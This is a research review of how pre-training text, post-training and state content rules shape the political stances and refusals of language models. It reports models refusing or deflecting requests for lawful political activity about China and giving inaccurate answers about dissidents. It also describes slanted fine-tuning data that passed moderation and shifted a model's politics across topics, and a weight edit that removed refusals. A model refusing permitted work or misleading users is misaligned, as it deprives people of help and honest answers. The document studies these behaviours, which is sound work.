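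The Chinese and Emirati models moved in the same direction as the American one, but further. The shifts imply that the three base models were about 2.4 points apart on the 2022 questions, while the post-trained versions were almost in the same place. Post-training seems to have made models from three countries more alike on American domestic policy, which supports the convergence claim. But one model per country is very little evidence, and the comparison doesn't explain why the developers' methods had similar effects.

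An earlier study found the same direction with different questions and free-text answers. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models 89 statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass. They used three versions of each statement, one of them politically reversed, with ten different openings. A classifier sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement and neutrality, and the score was

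score = (*B*(right) − *B*(left)) / 2

where *B* is the share of answers agreeing with one side's statements minus the share disagreeing. The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Base models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families scored around 0, and the post-trained versions were further left in all three families.

### Why a base model's score is hard to interpret

A base model has learned to continue text, so it may follow a survey question with another question, or with an answer in the voice of any plausible author. Faulborn and colleagues warn that prompting may not be the best way to measure such a model. They had to discard many of the base models' answers, and the prompt's opening line could change whether a model appeared left-wing or right-wing. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when they asked for its opinion, but far right when they wrote "Please respond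 to the provided statement". The post-trained version scored on the left with the second wording.

Poor answers can also make a base model look more centrist than it is, just as random votes would pull a model towards the middle of the Dutch party scale. Suppose a model would score −2.75 if it always responded to the content of the questions, but it does so in only 20% of its answers and the rest average 0. Its score would then be −0.55. Post-training that only taught the model to answer questions would move the score to −2.75 without changing its underlying lean.

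Aldahoul and colleagues guarded against one form of this problem by presenting the answer options in both orders. The three base models mostly gave the same answers each time (agreement above 0.85), so they weren't simply picking the first option. But a model that answered "Support" to everything would also pass this check, and it would look centrist on a balanced survey. The base models did give a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as inconsistent as the median voter's. Reporting separate yes rates, as recommended for votes, would show whether acquiescence was the cause.

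Ceron and colleagues provide evidence that some of the lean exists before post-training. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the post-trained versions on each of eight policy issues, though more weakly, and on two issues its stance was not statistically significant. The researchers also classified samples of the training text and found that political documents were rarer in the post-training data (about 2.5%, against 5.4% in pre-training) but more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pre-training collections, compared with 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data used for post-training.

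Across the eight issues, the stances in a model's training text correlated with the model's stances at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. These figures can't show that each model got its positions from its own data. The pre-training collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well.

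Together, these studies suggest that the direction of a model's political leanings comes in large part from pre-training text, and that post-training makes its positions stronger and more consistent. How much post-training adds is less certain, because any error in the base model's score also affects the measured difference between the base and post-trained models. Researchers can reduce this problem by first giving the base model some short, non-political assistant training, so that both versions can answer questions.

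Post-training may also change answers to direct questions more than it changes other behaviour. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews work on social prejudice in which post-trained models showed less explicit bias but still showed implicit bias. In one study, models showed little overt prejudice when the prompt named a person's race, but substantial prejudice when it signalled race through African American English. Political views may not follow the same pattern, but comparing base and post-trained models with survey questions alone couldn't detect such a gap.

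### Chinese state media in the training text

Waight and colleagues used the second kind of comparison, extra training on chosen text, to study the influence of Chinese state media. This experiment is the third of six studies in their paper, and the others examine whether commercial models show the same influence.

**Study 1**, the CulturaX comparison described earlier, matched 1.64% of the Chinese web documents to state-coordinated text. The researchers compared the documents with 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They counted a web document as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of a state article. The matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but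 only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also counted copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Study 2 tested whether commercial models had been trained on state media text, since their developers don't disclose their training data. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, but not that the phrases changed their political answers.

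Study 3 directly tested how training on state-controlled news affects a model's answers. The researchers further pre-trained Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web text. They then gave every version the same assistant training in English, because base models are difficult to question. GPT-4o judged which answers to 144 political prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government.

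After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had no effect. This percentage doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that it was not and called China a democracy.

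Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the additional effect of scripted news over the other sets is a better estimate of what state scripting adds. Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, because the state media came last in training and models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last. In a commercial model's training data, such text is mixed with everything else.

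In Study 4, researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that weren't about China. When a language model judged the answers, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

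**Study 5** repeated the test with questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern.

The model and its developer stay the same in these two studies, so the differences can't come from model origin. But the studies don't isolate the effect of pre-training. Developers may do more post-training in English than in Chinese, which could make the English answers more cautious or critical. The wording of the translated questions may also matter, as it did for some of Lim and Röttger's issues.

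Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries where the press was less free, models portrayed the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The trend appeared only for questions about the country itself, and it held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The result fits the explanation from the China case. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text they put online, so the result would be weak evidence without the training experiment.

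### Whether the results hold for newer models

The paper appeared in 2026, but most of its models were old by then.

| Study | Models | When the researchers ran it | Later repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web text | None | March–April 2024 | None |
| 2. Memorised phrases | GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus | January 2025 | Models current in 2026 |
| 3. Extra training | Llama 2 13B | March 2024–January 2025 | Llama 3.1 |
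| 4. Chinese and English | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus | November 2023–May 2024 | Models current in 2026 |
| 5. Real users' questions | Same as study 4 | September 2024 | None |
| 6. 37 countries | Same as study 4 | January–February 2025 | Models current in 2026 |

Waight and colleagues published the results of the repetitions with current models on a companion website. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones did, and completed them at least as often as general web phrases. The relationship with press freedom also held, with a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much answers in its own language favoured the government.

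The language difference therefore also appears in newer models. The training experiment, however, used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. It is unknown how much the same articles would shift a large model from late 2026, which has already been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

Models from different developers can differ even when prompted in the same language. In a separate test, Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts, in both English and Chinese. Among nine newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the most favourable to China in both languages. Such a gap could come from a different mix of training text, post-training, or Chinese developers' legal duties, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

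### Narrow training with broad effects

Post-training can shift a model's politics on subjects the training examples never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and didn't mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

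A judge model then scored the trained models' answers on unrelated topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics moved the answers 0.186 to the right on average, and training on left-leaning economics moved them 0.168 to the left. Training data that a company might actually use had similar effects. Training on 62 business and finance answers with a right-wing or left-wing slant produced shifts about three quarters as large. Training on 50 workplace answers that treated individual complaints as signs of structural problems moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics had.

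Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's instructions instead of training on them. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other topics. Training therefore does more than trigger associations between opinions that the model had already learned. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a mechanism behind the spread across topics by training four models on six political topics, one topic at a time. It distinguishes "general political neurons", which are involved in political stances across topics, from neurons specific to one topic.

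Some results suggest that the models also became less cautious. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave more extreme answers than the original both to prompts designed to draw out hard-right views (0.28, against 0.09) and to prompts designed to draw out hard-left ones (0.31, against 0.11). A move to the right alone wouldn't have the second effect. Even the model trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original, perhaps because the extra training weakened the lean from earlier post-training.

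The size of the effect varies widely. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning model differed significantly from the original on only two of ten topics, while the left-leaning model differed on all ten. Commercial post-training uses far more varied data, so a few hundred slanted examples would probably have less influence there.

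A developer who trains a model to give approved answers on a few subjects could accidentally change its answers on others. A broad political difference between models from different countries therefore doesn't prove that their developers intended it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic pursue neutrality

Some developers do try to control the political effects of post-training. OpenAI's stated aim is that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that the company built to measure its progress and guide fixes. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic asked from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model looks for five faults:

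- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Among those earlier models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers, so a grader from another company would make the improvement more convincing.

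OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, most of which are not about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. OpenAI adds in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, and that users can adjust the chatbot's tone without changing the facts it gives.

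Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", which means treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Besides rewarding the character traits described earlier, Anthropic built an automated test and ran it on six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded pairs of answers, and the company used GPT-5 to check the grading on a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that makes this mistake could miss bias in a model that answers both sides politely but completes the task for only one.

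Anthropic has kept political tests in its more recent safety documents. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on political bias and even-handedness. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 added multi-turn election-integrity tests, which Opus 5 failed less often than Opus 4.8 did.

These tests don't measure where a model falls on a left-right scale. OpenAI's score, for instance, would be the same for two models that volunteered political opinions equally often, even if one gave left-wing opinions and the other right-wing ones. A model could do well on either company's test and still choose left-wing answers when a survey forces it to pick. The companies' results are therefore compatible with the leftward shifts that Aldahoul and colleagues found in other developers' models. Outsiders can't measure what neutrality training changed in ChatGPT or Claude, because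 neither company releases the base versions.

### Combining the two comparisons

To explain why two countries' models differ, a researcher would ideally take two copies of each country's base model and give one copy each country's post-training. The invented scores below show how favourable the four resulting models are to the Chinese government, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | American post-training | Chinese post-training |
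|---|---|---|
| American base model | 30 | 55 |
| Chinese base model | 40 | 65 |

The finished American model scores 30 and the finished Chinese model scores 65. Of the 35-point difference, 10 points come from the base model and 25 from post-training. The difference can be split this way only because changing the base model has the same effect under either kind of post-training. If the Chinese base model with Chinese post-training scored 80 instead of 65, switching from the American to the Chinese base model would add 10 points under American post-training but 25 under Chinese post-training. The researcher would then have to report both figures, because no single percentage could describe the contribution of the training text.

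Few developers publish their post-training data, so researchers can rarely fill in the whole table. But OLMo 3's data are public, and a researcher could use them to post-train a Chinese and an American base model of similar size in the same way. Any remaining difference between the two, in either language, would have to come from the base models. If that difference were much smaller than the one between the developers' own finished assistants, the developers' post-training would be the more likely cause of the rest of the gap.

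## Testing for the effect of state content rules

Even when a political difference clearly comes from post-training, the reason for it may be unclear. A developer that trains its model to avoid a subject may be obeying the law, pleasing its customers or following its own judgement. A researcher needs to know what state content rules require, which companies they apply to and when they took effect before attributing the difference to them.

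### What the rules require

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) sets out the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment before release and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

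The Measures don't cover everything a Chinese developer makes. Article 2 exempts organisations that don't offer their service to the public in China, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article about tests of Alibaba's Qwen models. Pan and Xu describe government approval as a requirement for all Chinese models, which is a broader requirement than the one in Articles 2 and 17.

A technical standard turns these general bans into a test with numbers. The first version, TC260-003, appeared in February 2024, and its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Central European think tank on Asia, describes the main requirements:

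- The provider submits 2,000 test questions on several kinds of risk, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them.
- The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions.
- The provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

An acceptable response can be either a refusal or an answer within official limits, so a model that refuses every question about Tiananmen and one that always gives the official account could both pass. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a developer is ignoring the rules.

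By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the filing, according to CEIAS. The CAC also enforces the rules after release. Pan and Xu cite a CAC report on a campaign from April to July 2025, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. The rules therefore affect training data as well as post-training and filters. A study that compared only models with identical training data would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

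President Trump's July 2025 order against "ideological agendas" in AI restricts which models federal agencies may buy, not what a chatbot may tell the public, so companies that don't want federal contracts don't have to comply. If the order affects models, the change should be largest among companies that sell to the government. The order can't explain the answers of any model released before July 2025.

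### Refusals by Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events that censors had removed posts about from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nine models each question in 100 separate conversations per language, which gave 14,500 answers per model in each language. The exception was Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese and with fewer conversations at some settings.

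| Model | Origin | Year | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | Between 0% and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | United States | 2023, 2025 | 0% |

(CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.)

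Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. However, the nine models come from only six families, four Chinese and two American, so even if origin had no effect, the two American families would have the two lowest refusal rates one time in 15. The gap is large enough to make chance a poor explanation, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate for Chinese developers in general.

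The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the foreign models by this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Inaccuracy is weaker evidence of censorship than refusal, because a model may also give a false answer when its training text contains little about a person.

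Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than regulation. Chinese developers might have less computing power, or customers who prefer cautious chatbots. If so, their models should also refuse less sensitive political questions more often than foreign models do. But on 30 such questions, about subjects the Chinese government allows people to discuss, the gap in refusals was much smaller. This is strong evidence that general caution and poor technology don't fully explain the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

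An effect concentrated on sensitive questions does less to rule out training data as the cause. Decades of censorship have removed information about protests and dissidents from the Chinese web, while less sensitive subjects remain. Gaps in the training text would therefore also affect the sensitive questions most.

Comparing languages helps test whether gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals. If they did, a model should refuse more in Chinese than in English. All the models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This suggests that these gaps aren't the whole cause. It doesn't show how much they contribute, because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another, as Waight and colleagues found in a training experiment with state media.

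ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, is also the only one in the study from before the Measures took effect. We would expect this if the Measures caused the refusals. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the low rate. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need versions of the same model from before and after the Measures.

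Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals, because they observed existing models at particular times rather than running an experiment that assigned the rules to only some developers. They argue that other explanations can't account for the whole gap, but accept that training data and engineering choices may account for part of it.

### The same request about China and about other countries

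A researcher can avoid some of the differences between developers by comparing answers from the same model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* with four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models with downloadable weights.

Their first test still compared countries. It used 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and surveillance, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. They calculated

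extra political gap = (*P*(China) − *N*(China)) − (*P*(US) − *N*(US))

where *P* and *N* are the refusal rates for political and non-political requests. The result was 18.4 percentage points, which suggests that Chinese models are especially reluctant on political subjects. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a gap at least this large (*p* = 0.243). When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap fell to −0.9 points. The test therefore found no reliable difference between the two countries.

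This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu's findings. Pan and Xu asked mostly for information about Chinese politics, while these requests asked for help with authoritarian acts in general. An American developer has its own reasons to train a model not to help rig an election.

In the second, more informative test, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, that were identical except for the cities and the name of the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

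| | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | China minus foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 62.1 points |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 22.9 points |

A model's general caution can't explain the 62-point gap, because the model and the activity stay the same. In one example, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels for petitions in Chinese cities.

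The American models' gap is a useful baseline. The Measures are unlikely to make an American model refuse, so some of the reluctance probably has other causes, such as the danger to a user who organises a petition in China. Chinese models may refuse for the same reason. The difference between the two gaps, about 39 points, is therefore a better estimate of what is particular to Chinese models than the full 62. This estimate could still be too low or too high, because the American models' refusal rate outside China was already near zero and had little room to fall.

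The requests also varied in whether they asked for help organising people or only expressing an opinion. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors remove posts with the potential for collective action more readily than posts that criticise the government. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern, refusing 59.7% of the requests to organise people and 32.6% of the requests to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7% of organising requests, compared with 23.6% of opinion requests. For comparable activities with no political content, the gap was only 8 percentage points.

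This resemblance makes political restrictions a more likely cause than ordinary safety training. But the American models also refused organising requests more often, by 14.5 points, so the pattern isn't unique to Chinese models. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government, which makes them less selective than the censors in the earlier research. Three of the four correctly classified such criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time, so those three weren't simply confusing it with organising.

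How models avoided a request depended on the language. In Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests were deflections, such as recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between models from China and models from other countries was about 20 points in Chinese, 42 points smaller than in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened this gap, but it was still smaller than in English. These Chinese results are preliminary, but they show why a count of refusals can miss much of a rule's effect, even with the careful handling of missing answers described earlier.

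Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models treat activity in China differently, but their test doesn't show whether the difference came from legal compliance, safety training or the text the models learned from. They don't claim that Chinese regulation caused it.

### When the restrictions spread to other countries

CEIAS found that the official Chinese position can also appear in answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions, on topics from food to political opposition, about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. Claude scored each answer from 0, for no unnecessary mention of China, to 3, for an answer that barely discussed the country in question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

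The table shows the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. The topic of a question affected Kimi's answers more than the relations between China and the country in question. CEIAS attributes this to Chinese regulation, because training a model to recognise sensitive subjects may make it react to words such as "opposition" in any context.

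That is plausible, but the study included no foreign models for comparison and asked each model each question only once per language. It also used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may run modified versions of the models or add their own instructions. The large differences between the four models also show that the same national rules don't produce the same behaviour in every company's products.

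Such spillover would complicate Liu and colleagues' comparison. If rules about China also make a model avoid the politics of other countries, subtracting its refusals about those countries removes part of the rules' effect.

### Russian models and Russian politicians

Noels and colleagues found that two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Both had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both gave canned refusals, which suggests filters separate from the models themselves. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied that there were many websites on the topic and linked to a search engine.

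Attributing this to a particular Russian law would be premature. Noels and colleagues did not test the effect of any Russian rule, and a company may avoid domestic politicians because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or informal pressure. Russian law could also affect models through the training text, which the developers of TildeOpen considered one-sided on some subjects.

With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, so a domestic pattern in refusals doesn't require state censorship. Baidu is subject to the Chinese rules, but its Wenxiaoyan model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures. Instead, it often left out details that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence of omission is limited because few Chinese figures had details that so many models mentioned. Still, a test that counted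 only refusals would rank Gemini as more restricted than Wenxiaoyan.

### Tests from companies with something to sell

Most tests of the newest models are by companies, and their results seem to conflict. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test in which Vals AI, an American evaluation company, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The company scored the answers from −1 (least favourable to China's official positions) to +1 (most favourable). Some Chinese models were openly critical of China. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations.

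Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a less favourable result on 28 September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Only 17–41% of each model's answers were balanced. The rest repeated the official position, evaded the question or were refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and Mistral Small to 92%.

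The two results are compatible. The critical answer came from GLM, whose developer, Z.ai, was not among the three companies in Aleph Alpha's test. An average score can also come from a mixture of critical and official answers. Ozerov found that Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and an earlier GLM model had the largest increase between languages in the CEIAS test. So an English answer that criticises the Chinese government doesn't show how the model would answer in Chinese.

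Both tests also found that models avoid criticism in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. These differences are consistent with a standard that accepts both refusals and approved answers.

Vals AI added a system prompt saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. The answers were generally less favourable to China when the prompt named the United States than when it named China. This shows that models adjust to what they are told about their users, but not how the law affects them, because the prompt doesn't change which rules apply to the developer.

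Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies and so benefits if buyers distrust Chinese models. Vals AI has a less direct interest. It sells model evaluations, so it gains when buyers think models need testing, whichever model does well. Independent researchers should rescore a sample of the answers before anyone treats the percentages as established, although neither interest makes the numbers wrong.

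A third company test comes closer to showing where the restriction lies. Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, a judge model classed 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions as censored before the company edited the model's weights, and 4 afterwards. If the new answers are accurate, the model already had the information, so missing training data can't explain the original answers. But Interpretic didn't name the judge or publish its method in detail, and it warns that substantial answers aren't necessarily correct. It also distributes the edited model, so it benefits from a large improvement. The article reports finding no independent replication by 1 November 2026.

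Chinese content rules can also affect models that Chinese regulators don't oversee. Aleph Alpha found the Communist Party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company NVIDIA. It attributes this to training examples that DeepSeek and Qwen had generated. These were only about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples, or less than 0.04%, so the explanation needs to be tested by training the same model without them. If this explanation is correct, Chinese rules can affect American models too, and comparing models from the two countries will underestimate the effect of those rules.

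### Which designs isolate regulation best

The best design would compare the same developers' models before and after a change in the rules. The designs below are ranked by how well they separate the effect of regulation from the effects of training data, market demand and company choice.

| Rank | Design | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same developers before and after a rule change, with unaffected developers for comparison | Lasting differences between companies and markets | Other changes at the same time |
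| 2 | Same model in a service covered by the rules and one that is exempt | Training data and model design | Different customers and hosts |
| 3 | Same model before and after an edit that removes refusals | Missing information | Law or company choice |
| 4 | Same request about China and another country | General caution | Training text, safety training or company choice |
| 5 | Sensitive and less sensitive questions across countries | Poor technology and general caution | Censored training text or company choice |
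| 6 | Overall refusal rates across countries | Very little | Almost any difference between developers |

Comparing languages is a useful addition to any of these designs, but it would rank low by itself because the effects of the law, the training text and the wording can all differ between languages.

As an example of the first design, suppose researchers test models that several developers released before and after a new rule. The invented numbers below are the percentages of answers that are either refusals or restatements of the official position, counted together because the Chinese standard allows both.

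| Developers and questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, sensitive | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Chinese, less sensitive | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Foreign, sensitive | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Foreign, less sensitive | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The estimated effect is

(30 − 5) − (2 − 1) = 24 points

The first subtraction removes any general rise in caution among Chinese developers, and the second removes changes in how developers everywhere handle sensitive subjects. The estimate is still wrong if something other than the rule changed how Chinese developers handled sensitive subjects at the same time, or if companies adapted before the rule took effect.

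Researchers could start with ChatGLM, because its developer has continued to release models in the GLM family. They could compare the early downloadable versions with later ones to see whether the answers changed soon after August 2023. One family isn't enough, though, and later versions also differ in size and training, which could also affect the answers. Researchers could include more developers if they tested the effect of the new standard of November 2025, but it replaced an earlier standard, so companies' obligations may have changed little.

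The second design uses the exemption in Article 2. A researcher could put the same questions, in Chinese, to a company's public service in China and to the same model weights hosted abroad. Differences in the answers would show what the Chinese service adds through filters and instructions. Pan and Xu saw an example in manual tests of Ernie Bot, which erased whole conversations after certain questions. This design cannot detect restrictions in the weights themselves, because both services share them. If the two services give the same answers, the rules may have had no effect, or the developer may have built their effect into the weights.

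The effect of the American procurement order could be tested in a similar way if a company sells one version of a model to federal agencies and another to the public. Where there is only one version, researchers would have to compare models from companies that seek federal contracts with models from companies that don't, before and after July 2025. Because companies choose whether to seek those contracts, researchers would also need to check that the two groups' models were moving in the same political direction before the order. Otherwise, a later difference may only continue an earlier one.
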